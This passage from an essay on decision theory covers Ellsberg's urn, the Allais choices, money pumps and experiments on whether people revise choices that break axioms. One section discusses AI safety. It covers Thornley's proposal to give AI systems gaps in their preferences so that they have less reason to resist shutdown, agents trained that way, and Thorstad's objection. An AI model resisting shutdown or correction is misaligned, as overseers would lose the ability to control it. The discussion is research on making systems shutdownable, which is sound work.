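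McClennen's argument is weaker in the urn game. An agent who learns that the ball is not yellow values the bet on red at 0, but would have valued X at 4.33. This later self would rather never have entered, so keeping to the plan benefits only the earlier self. The argument is more persuasive against paying to be bound to red, since both selves would prefer to make the same bet without the fee.

According to Buchak, the philosopher David Gauthier doubts that earlier and later selves are like different people. A person's own past concerns may stop mattering once they no longer hold them, whereas other people's concerns always deserve to be taken seriously. Gauthier recommends sophisticated choice in most cases, but resolute choice when sophisticated choice would be worse for all the agent's selves. On this view, Rhoda would keep to her plan, but the urn agent could take X.

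Machina's view that a risk already borne can still matter avoids the objection in a different way. An agent in the urn game could say that they chose a bet with a known two-thirds chance of winning, and that the chance was known partly because the bet included yellow. If this still matters to them after yellow has been ruled out, they prefer red, so betting on red doesn't go against their present preferences. But they still have to answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's question of why it should matter.

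Hanany and Klibanoff's agent also ends up with no preference for black, but does so by adjusting beliefs. In the urn game, the agent acts as if there were at least 15 red balls, although nobody has told them this.

There may also be times when people should not act on their present preferences. Thoma (2024) points out in *Preferences* that when a choice is difficult, people usually form a preference only near the end of deliberating. They begin with what they like and dislike about each option, and they can go wrong when they combine these into an overall ranking. Someone who acts against a present preference may therefore still serve their deeper concerns.

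Thoma is responding to the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, who argues that people may keep circular preferences as long as they sometimes choose against them. Thoma suggests that people could use a rule from the theory of tournaments to decide when to do so. The rule excludes option A if they prefer some option B both to A and to everything they prefer A to.

The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. The rule allows them to end up with any of these amounts, but not with one lump and a fee. This is because one lump without the fee is better than one lump with it, and also beats two lumps, the only option that one lump with the fee beats. So the drinker must refuse when the seller offers to end the trading for a fee, even though they expect to end up with two lumps and would rather pay the fee and keep one.

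The coffee drinker can apply this rule to a whole series of choices because their preferences stay the same throughout, but the urn agent's preferences change. If the agent judges the three plans by their preferences at the start, the rule allows only entering and betting on red. If they judge the plans by their preferences after learning that the ball is not yellow, it allows only X. The rule doesn't specify which set of preferences to use.

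In the earlier *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that an agent could avoid a money pump by departing from their preferences at a crucial moment, or by adjusting them briefly. She concludes that the standard requirements of decision theory apply only to people who want to be disposed to choose the same way over time and in different situations. Someone who doesn't care about such steadiness could keep their circular preferences and deal with each money pump as it came up.

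### Tossing a coin to be fair

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to keep to a plan because abandoning it would take something away from someone. The economist Peter Diamond described an official who can give a good to only one of two people and has no reason to favour either. Many people think the official should toss a coin, even though the official has no preference about which of them gets it.

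Bradley and Stefánsson suggest in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that this is because a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half the value of the good. For example, if the value of a chance is the square root of its probability, a 50% chance is worth 0.71 to each of two people, or 1.41 in total. Giving the good to one of them for certain is worth only 1.

They then add a third person, R. The official can give the good to R or toss a coin between B and G, in which case the winner bears a small cost. An official who cares about fair chances prefers to toss the coin. But once the coin has landed, the official can no longer use the result to treat anyone fairly, and giving the good to R would avoid the cost. A sophisticated official who expected to think this way would give the good to R at the start.

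Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people toss coins and accept the results all the time. If B wins and the official gives the good to R instead, the official takes back the chances that B and G were supposed to have. The official can foresee having this reason to honour the result, and so can toss the coin expecting to keep to the plan. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination of foresight and resolve "wise choice".

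The same reasoning explains why the official shouldn't toss the coin again after B wins, a puzzle that Machina also discussed. An official who always tosses again when B wins the first toss gives B only a one in four chance overall, and G three in four, even though the second toss might seem just as fair as the first.

Whether the official violates consequentialism depends on how we describe the outcomes. If an outcome includes only who gets the good, the official violates consequentialism by letting the past affect the choice. If it also includes the chances people had, honouring the result leads to a better outcome than ignoring it, and the official can be a consequentialist.

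Bradley and Stefánsson do not think this defence extends to the urn. The agent gains nothing lasting from having once had a bet with known odds, and betting on red after the news means ignoring what they have learned. Bradley and Stefánsson propose giving up reduction instead. Betting on red after hearing that the ball isn't yellow has the same payoffs as a bet on red or yellow made at the start. But an agent who will hear the news first knows they will be choosing when the odds for red are unknown, and may value the plan at less than 6.67 for that reason. They could then take X without feeling they had missed something better.

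They treat the Allais preferences in the same way. In Raiffa's two-stage version, someone who wants to avoid risk or regret can announce in advance that they will take the certain million if they draw a white ball, whatever an orange ball pays, and then do so. The same person might still choose the riskier gamble if they had to make a single choice before the draw, because neither option would then guarantee anything.

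This removes the broken plans, but the agent must now value two courses of action differently even though both pay the same whichever ball is drawn, and will still prefer to bet before hearing the news. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that avoiding news is sometimes sensible. An official who wants to use a coin fairly should decide which side stands for which person before finding out how it landed. The official has a good reason because two people benefit from the chance, but the agent at the urn has only their own winnings to think about, and critics of ambiguity aversion deny that known odds have any value beyond those winnings.

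### Agents who cannot rank every option

Planning may also help people who have gaps in their preferences. For example, someone might be unable to rank a career in the army against one in the church, even when the army job pays another $500. If they were indifferent between the two careers, the extra money would make them prefer the army. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that examples of this type need not show any problem for rational choice.

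Gaps seem to make people exploitable. Suppose this person has an offer of the army career with the extra $500. They have no preference against swapping it for the church, or against later swapping the church for the army career without the $500. So they could make both swaps and lose $500 for nothing.

This matters in AI safety because some researchers have argued that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility to avoid pursuing dominated strategies. "Dominated" is used in a weaker sense here: the agent likes the result less than another available one, though it need not be worse in every state. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences can simply refuse any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the person who has given up the army career with the extra $500 keeps the church career. According to *Beyond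 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen (2023) developed this reply into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

The policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that their preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming. It could require this here only if the person preferred the lower-paid army career to the church. But they would then prefer the better-paid army career to both, and would never have given it up. An agent who doesn't look ahead might also keep the lower-paid army career when two swaps would have led to the better-paid one. Thornley therefore adds that an agent should avoid any series of trades if another available series leads to something they prefer.

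The policy also works in the urn game for an agent who prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every assignment in the full set. If they enter and learn that the ball is not yellow, they have no preference between black and red. But they have turned down X, which is better under every assignment than entering and betting on black, so under the policy they must bet on red. The resolute agent who follows the maxmin rule makes the same bet, but has to overcome a preference for black.

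The main objection is that the policy lets options that are no longer available affect a choice. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still within reach matter. Gustafsson relies on this principle in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and he finds the money-pump argument for complete preferences compelling. If separability holds, the person can't be irrational to swap the church for the lower-paid army career, and the fault must lie earlier. Thornley replies that the debate about AI concerns how advanced systems will behave. A system could easily remember what it has turned down, and would have good reason to if this protected it without sacrificing any of its preferences. This is a strong reply to a prediction about machines, but it doesn't show that separability is false as a requirement of rationality. Anyone deciding whether to fill the gaps in their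 preferences still has to decide whether to accept separability.

Critics also object that the policy gradually removes the gaps in a person's preferences. Once the person has given up the better-paid army career, they will always choose the church over the lower-paid army career, just as if they preferred the church. Thornley accepts that this can happen, but points out that an agent would have to face a very wide range of choices before all the gaps disappeared.

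More recently, researchers have asked whether gaps in preferences are useful in AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers an AI assistant that can leave a decision to a person. If the assistant is allowed to treat some options as incomparable, leaving the decision to a rational person is never a dominated choice. However, leaving it to a person who makes mistakes is always dominated if the assistant has no uncertainty.

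Thornley wants to use gaps to make AI systems easier to shut down. A system with no preference between running longer and running shorter would have less reason to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in simple games where they collect coins on a grid. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents perform badly when more time would be useful. In one example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent trained in the usual way presses the button and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about the game's length presses it only half the time, and would do the same however many coins the longer game offered.

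Thorstad compares this agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that it can make the game longer. But the agent hasn't ended up with an outcome it likes less than one it could have had, because it doesn't prefer five steps with two coins to two steps with fewer coins. The designers are the ones who lose out, because they wanted the coins.

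## Which preference gives way: the arguments and the experiments

Planning lets an agent keep a preference that would otherwise lead to a loss. An agent who would rather give up a preference has to decide which one, because an inconsistency involves at least two preferences and finding it does not show which of them is mistaken.

Dietrich and colleagues imagine someone who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. If this person's underlying preferences are transitive, at least one of the three choices must be a mistake. But we can't tell from the cycle alone which choice came from an error in thinking, so we don't know which one to correct. The coffee drinker has the same difficulty. Reversing any one of their three preferences would make the set consistent, but their favourite depends on which one they reverse. If they reverse their preference for three lumps of sugar over one, their favourite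 becomes one lump. If they reverse the preference for one over two, it becomes two lumps, and if they reverse the preference for two over three, it becomes three.

### Three repairs for the urn

Suppose an agent with Ellsberg's preferences replaces their set of probability assignments with a single one, keeping the chance of black at one third. The table gives the value of each bet under the old maxmin rule and under three possible single assignments.

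| Beliefs | Black | Red | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin with the full set | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Red 1/3, yellow 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Red 2/3, yellow 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Red 0, yellow 2/3 | 3.33 | 0 | 10 | 6.67 |

If each color has a one-third chance, the agent becomes indifferent between the two options in each pair. If red has a two-thirds chance, they still prefer red or yellow to black or yellow, but they now prefer red to black. If red has no chance, they still prefer black to red, but they now prefer black or yellow to red or yellow.

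All three replacements prevent the dominated result in the urn game. With equal thirds, the agent takes X, as Maya did. If the chance of red is two thirds, X is worth only 4.33, so the agent enters. After the news, they still think red is twice as likely as black, so they bet on red as planned. If the chance of red is zero, X is worth 11 and the best way of entering is worth 10, so the agent takes X.

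Which replacement makes the smallest change depends on how the agent measures change. Each of the two extreme replacements alters the value of only one bet, by 6.67, while equal thirds alters two bets, by 3.33 each. An agent who wants to alter the fewest bets will choose an extreme, and one who wants to avoid any large alteration will choose equal thirds. Adding up the alterations doesn't help, because the total is 6.67 in all three cases and for any other chance of red between zero and two thirds. Nor can the agent keep whichever preference is stronger, because under the old rule each preferred bet is worth 3.33 more than its alternative.

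The agent therefore needs a reason other than consistency, and the obvious one is evidence. To give red a chance of two thirds, they would have to be certain that the urn has no yellow balls, and nobody has told them so. They could keep one preference with a less extreme assumption. For example, if they treat the urn as having 29 red balls and 31 yellow ones, a bet on red is worth 3.22 and they still slightly prefer black, but nobody has told them that the urn has this mix either.

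An explanation of where the preferences came from would also help. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they are used to dealing with opponents who can manipulate the odds. If that is right, both preferences come from the same misplaced suspicion, and an agent who drops it should revise both. This favours equal thirds, provided the agent has no other reason to expect more red balls than yellow. An agent who finds the explanation unconvincing lacks this reason to treat both as mistaken.

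### What revising costs

Suppose the agent adopts equal thirds and later has to choose between a bet on black and a bet on red plus a bonus of 0.10. They choose red, which with the bonus is now worth 3.43 to them. By their old standard, they have given up a bet worth 3.33 for one worth 0.10, a loss of 3.23.

A naive agent who keeps the old preferences loses 1 in the urn game. We can compare these losses if the agent faces many separate urns and any combination of contents is possible, because the worst cases then add up. By the old standard, revising loses more than it saves if the agent meets more than about one choice with a bonus for every three urn games. That seems likely, because people often choose between known and unknown odds, for instance when they consider leaving a familiar job, while few will ever play a game like the one with X.

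The comparison also makes revision look better than it is, because the agent could avoid the loss through foresight or a policy such as Thornley's. Someone may well regret giving up a preference they care about to prevent an unlikely loss that a little planning would have prevented anyway.

Gustafsson would say that it doesn't matter how rare the game is. This may be right about rationality, but it leaves open whether the agent has a good practical reason to change, since a person can admit that a habit is irrational and still find it too much trouble to break.

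By the agent's new standard, however, they lose nothing by revising. They were offered two equally good bets and took the one with the bonus. The choices made under each standard are acceptable by that standard, so the agent can't decide between the standards by working out what they lose by revising, because they would need to have chosen a standard already to work that out.

### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

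This difficulty may seem to leave an incoherent agent with no reason to become more coherent. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, which leaves them $1 poorer. If a critic objects that they have lost money for nothing, they could answer that each swap was fair by their own standards, so the two together were fair as well. By repeating such swaps in either direction, they could get from any sum of money to any other. If they trust the swaps, they should regard all sums as equally good, and then they have no reason to mind losing $1 or to prefer coherence to incoherence.

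Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion about themselves. People with careless opinions about the price of apples still prefer $2 to $1, and they are much surer of that preference than of either price. That greater certainty gives them a reason, by their own standards, to keep the preference for more money and settle on one price. An agent who is equally attached to every preference in the conflict has no such reason.

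The urn agent is an intermediate case. They prefer 11 to 10 at every stage of the game, whatever probabilities they use, so they have a firm reason to avoid the dominated result. But if they are equally attached to both of Ellsberg's preferences, this reason doesn't determine which one they should give up, or whether they should give up either rather than plan ahead.

Psychologists have sometimes assumed that people would resolve such conflicts easily. Dietrich and colleagues quote a passage from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk. In that passage, Kahneman and Tversky claim that decision makers normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Like Gilboa, they described no reasoning by which people would do this, but experiments can test whether people do.

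### Arguing with people about their choices

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, ran one of the first such experiments. He gave people decisions in which they were likely to break the standard axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. The free-form discussions let people explain themselves, but some may have changed their answers out of politeness to an expert rather than because they were convinced. Each discussion also concerned a particular decision, so a person who changed an answer had not necessarily accepted the axiom in general.

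In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people questions based on the Allais and Ellsberg choices, gave each person an argument for the choices they had not made, and then asked the questions again. Few people changed their minds, and breaking the sure-thing principle remained the most common response. The sample was very small, and the choices were hypothetical.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the Allais part of the experiment online with 147 people, who knew that the computer would pick one of their choices at random and pay them accordingly. Participants who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument like Savage's, and those who had followed it read an argument like Allais's.

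| First pair of choices | Argument shown | People | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle | For following it | 60 | 32 |
| Followed the principle | For the usual Allais choices | 87 | 33 |

The arguments changed many people's choices but had almost no effect on how many people broke the principle, which was 60 beforehand and 61 afterwards. At first, about as many of these people made the opposite of the usual Allais choices as made the usual ones. Afterwards, 50 made the usual choices and only 11 made the opposite ones. There is no well-known argument for the opposite pattern, and most of those who gave it up began to follow the principle.

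If the researchers had shown everyone only the argument for the principle, about half of the violators would have switched to following it, and the researchers might have concluded that Savage was right. If they had shown only the argument for Allais's choices, more than a third of the people who had followed the principle would have abandoned it. An experiment that presents only one side's argument can show that the argument is persuasive, but this is poor evidence that the other side's choices are mistakes.

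Obedience alone does not explain these results. People who only wanted to please the researchers should have given in to both arguments equally often, but the argument for the principle persuaded 53 per cent of those who read it, and the argument for Allais's choices persuaded 36 per cent. In a related experiment, people who saw both arguments were about as likely to switch as those who saw only the one against their choices. Some people may still have felt pressure, and the difference might also arise because people who broke the principle were more likely to have chosen carelessly.

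The conjunction fallacy seems easier to correct. In the experiment by Charness, Karni and Levin that Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite, small payments or a chance to consult others made it much less common. No expert explained the right answer in either treatment, so participants were probably not deferring to the experimenter.

But this result may not carry over to Ellsberg's choices. Someone who thinks snow on Monday is more likely than snow this week has made a mistake in a single comparison, and can correct it only by changing that comparison. Ellsberg's preferences conflict across two comparisons, so they can be made consistent in more than one way. Researchers can also pay people for the right answer to a question about probability, but a choice between black and red has no right answer to reward. Paying people whatever their bet wins gives them a reason to think carefully, but a careful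 person may still be averse to ambiguity.

### People who endorse a rule and then break it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid lecturing people by first asking them which rules they wanted to follow. They presented six standard axioms to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, as rules that could choose between lotteries for them. For example, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C could let the rule of transitivity pick A over C, or make that choice themselves. Participants didn't know which lotteries a rule would apply to, so they had a reason to select only rules they trusted in general.

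Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to produce rule violations. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of their original or revised decisions could determine their payment.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, to test whether people would agree to any rule an experimenter offered. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. On average, people selected about 85 per cent of the axioms and about 10 per cent of these control rules.

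Endorsing an axiom did not help people follow it. People who had selected an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows, in percentages, what people did about the violations. In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choices, or changed the choices without making them consistent.

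| Rule | Violations | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17 | 5 | 66 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41 | 0 | 55 |
| Independence | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49 | 21 | 29 |
| All control rules | 124 | 33 | 35 | 20 |

The usual Allais choices violate branch independence, the axiom that if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with the same thing in both should not change which lottery a person prefers. Independence holds that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one a person prefers. Stochastic dominance requires people to choose a lottery if it gives them at least as good a chance as the alternative of exceeding any given amount. This is a weaker sense of "dominance" than in the urn game, because it compares chances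 and not what each lottery pays in each state.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, when people resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices, they changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped the axiom. With the control rules, they dropped the rule more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they warn against generalising from the experiment's lotteries, which they selected because people tend to get them wrong.

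The total includes only 22 violations of branch independence, the axiom most relevant to Savage and Allais. The results for stochastic dominance are also hard to interpret. More people selected it than any other axiom, yet they left about half of their violations unchanged and dropped the rule in another fifth. Few people would defend choosing a lottery with worse chances, so many participants probably didn't see how the rule applied. Leaving a violation in place is therefore not good evidence that someone had a considered reason for it.

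### A less favourable test of the axioms

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to make it easier for people to reject an axiom. They left out the absurd control rules, which they suspected had made the real axioms look better. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They also let people reconsider all the choices related to an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict.

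They chose lotteries that might give someone a reason to break an axiom. In one pair, a number drawn from 1 to 100 determines the payoffs in euros.

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying 30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of paying 9 and the second only a 38 per cent chance. Stochastic dominance therefore requires choosing the first. But someone who does so may draw a number for which the first lottery pays nothing and the second would have paid 30. A person who fears regretting that outcome may prefer the second lottery, knowing full well that it offers a smaller chance of winning 9.

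Herweg and colleagues' main results come from 237 people at the University of Bonn, each tested on four axioms. They call a violation a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it, and intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. About a quarter of the 948 cases fitted one of these descriptions, and 70 per cent of those were intentional. The intentional share was 91 per cent for branch independence and 45 per cent for stochastic dominance. Another 112 people saw the lotteries in the format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. None broke stochastic dominance, but intentional violations of the other three axioms again greatly outnumbered mistakes.

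Much of the disagreement between the two experiments arises because they counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had endorsed an axiom before breaking it, whereas Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never endorsed it. When Herweg and colleagues left these people out, the share of violations that were intentional fell to 13 per cent for stochastic dominance, about 44 per cent for transitivity and for consistency (choosing the same way between lotteries with the same chances), and 63 per cent for branch independence. So among people who had endorsed an axiom, a clear majority of violations were mistakes only for stochastic dominance.

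The experiments also differ in how many people initially accepted the axioms. In Ohio, 82 per cent selected branch independence, compared with 40 per cent in Bonn. The participants and the explanations differed, and it isn't clear which mattered more. But if the explanation mattered, a person's acceptance of an axiom may be as sensitive to wording as the choices the axiom is supposed to correct.

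### Conviction, pressure or noise

People may revise in the same direction for different reasons. They may have understood and accepted the axiom, wanted to do what the experimenter seemed to expect, or chosen carelessly the first or second time.

Nielsen and Rehbeck thought that people might change their choices out of embarrassment if an expert explained an axiom to them, so they let people confront a rule that they had picked themselves. But people may also be embarrassed to break their own rules in front of someone. The control rules, which people had no good reason to follow, give a rough idea of how often people change their choices just to fit a rule. In the laboratory, they did this for 20 per cent of control-rule violations, compared with 47 per cent of axiom violations. Part of the 47 per cent may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow rules, although the few people who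 selected control rules may not have been typical.

The gap disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of violations for both rules, and dropped the rule in 24 per cent of violations for independence and 22 per cent for its opposite. People favoured independence at the start, when more of them selected it than its opposite, but their revisions give no sign that they found it more convincing once they saw what it required.

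Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online participants ten puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. If more reflective people are better judges, these results give independence less support than the overall figures do, though the puzzles measure only one kind of reflection.

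Mongin suggests a more direct use for such differences. Researchers could select participants in advance by some standard of rationality and see what they choose, or design the experiment so that it reveals which participants are rational. Either approach would exclude the choices of people who clicked through the screens. The choice of standard is crucial, because a researcher who selected only people who obey expected utility would be certain to find that rational people obey it.

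Tiredness is another source of noise. In the laboratory, people left 31 per cent of violations alone the first time they could revise choices for a given axiom and 40 per cent the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they selected more rules and so had more conflicts to deal with. The share they left alone rose from 33 to 65 per cent, and many of them had probably tired of the task.

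The same problem affects the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional. They count people as breaking an axiom intentionally if they never endorsed it, broke it and changed nothing, whether they had thought hard about it or just wanted to finish. People changed their view of the axiom in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes. Those who withdrew their support for an axiom after seeing their choices offer better evidence of conviction than those who changed nothing.

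Other researchers have let people revise their choices without mentioning any axiom. Breig and Feldman showed people how they had earlier divided money between risky prospects and let them change their choices. According to Herweg and colleagues, studies of this kind mostly find that people's choices become more consistent with expected utility. Since nobody had recommended an axiom, pressure to agree with one can't explain the change. This suggests that some of the original violations were slips that people could correct just by looking again.

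Nielsen and Rehbeck object that people who reconsider their choices without seeing the axiom have learned nothing new, so we can't tell whether they prefer their first choices or their second. The objection is reasonable, but their own experiment had no group that could reconsider the same choices without seeing the axiom, so we don't know how many people would have revised anyway.

### What the results can settle

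On the Humean view, each participant's considered reaction decides which preference gives way for that participant. If 70 per cent of people revised, this would not make the others wrong. While Maya is still undecided about her aversion to ambiguity, she could use such a figure to predict what she would conclude on reflection, but not as a reason to reach that conclusion.

People who keep both a rule and the choices that break it are harder for a Humean to classify. They pass Gilboa's test, because they have seen the conflict and don't wish to change, but they would fail Mongin's, because they go on breaking a rule they accept. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention a suggestion by Gilboa and others that people may reasonably follow a rule in some cases and their own judgement in others, without giving up either. Some participants may have thought this, but they had opted to let the rule determine their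 choices across the whole range of lotteries.

For a non-Humean, the results are evidence about the right answer only if people revise because they have noticed a good reason. Counting revisions doesn't show whether they have. In the Osnabrück experiment, many people found the argument for the sure-thing principle convincing and many found the argument against it convincing, so they can't all have been responding to a decisive reason. It would be more useful to know what those who changed their minds thought they had overlooked, and whether they could apply the argument to a new case.

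None of these experiments establishes which preference people give up when they accept an axiom. Someone persuaded of the sure-thing principle can take the safer gamble in both of Allais's pairs, as Savage did on reflection, or the riskier gamble in both. In the Osnabrück results, both count as the same correction. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their experiment was not designed to show whether revised choices are more or less cautious. They suggest financial advisers might help clients by holding them to axioms the clients accept, but an adviser who knows only that a client's choices conflict can't tell whether to recommend more risk or less.

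The experiments also provide little evidence about the urn. Those in Osnabrück, Ohio and Bonn all used known probabilities. Participants saw pairs or sets of choices that broke a rule, but nobody showed them that their preferences would lead them to pay to avoid free information or to end up with less whatever happened. Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that people who see such consequences will give up ambiguity aversion, and Siniscalchi doubts it. How often people revise their choices in response to an abstract axiom would not settle this disagreement, whether the rate was high or low.

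Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study dynamic consistency. A researcher could ask people to choose from both of Ellsberg's pairs and then play the urn game for money. The researcher would show those who turned down X and later bet on black that X would have paid 1 more whichever colour was drawn. They could then change either of their original choices, take X, commit to betting on red, or change nothing. A second group would reconsider the same choices without seeing this comparison, to show how many people revise simply because they get a second chance. A week later, both groups would play a game with different colours and payoffs. The researcher could then check whether those who had revised their preferences still held the new ones, and whether those who had only changed their plans could do so again.
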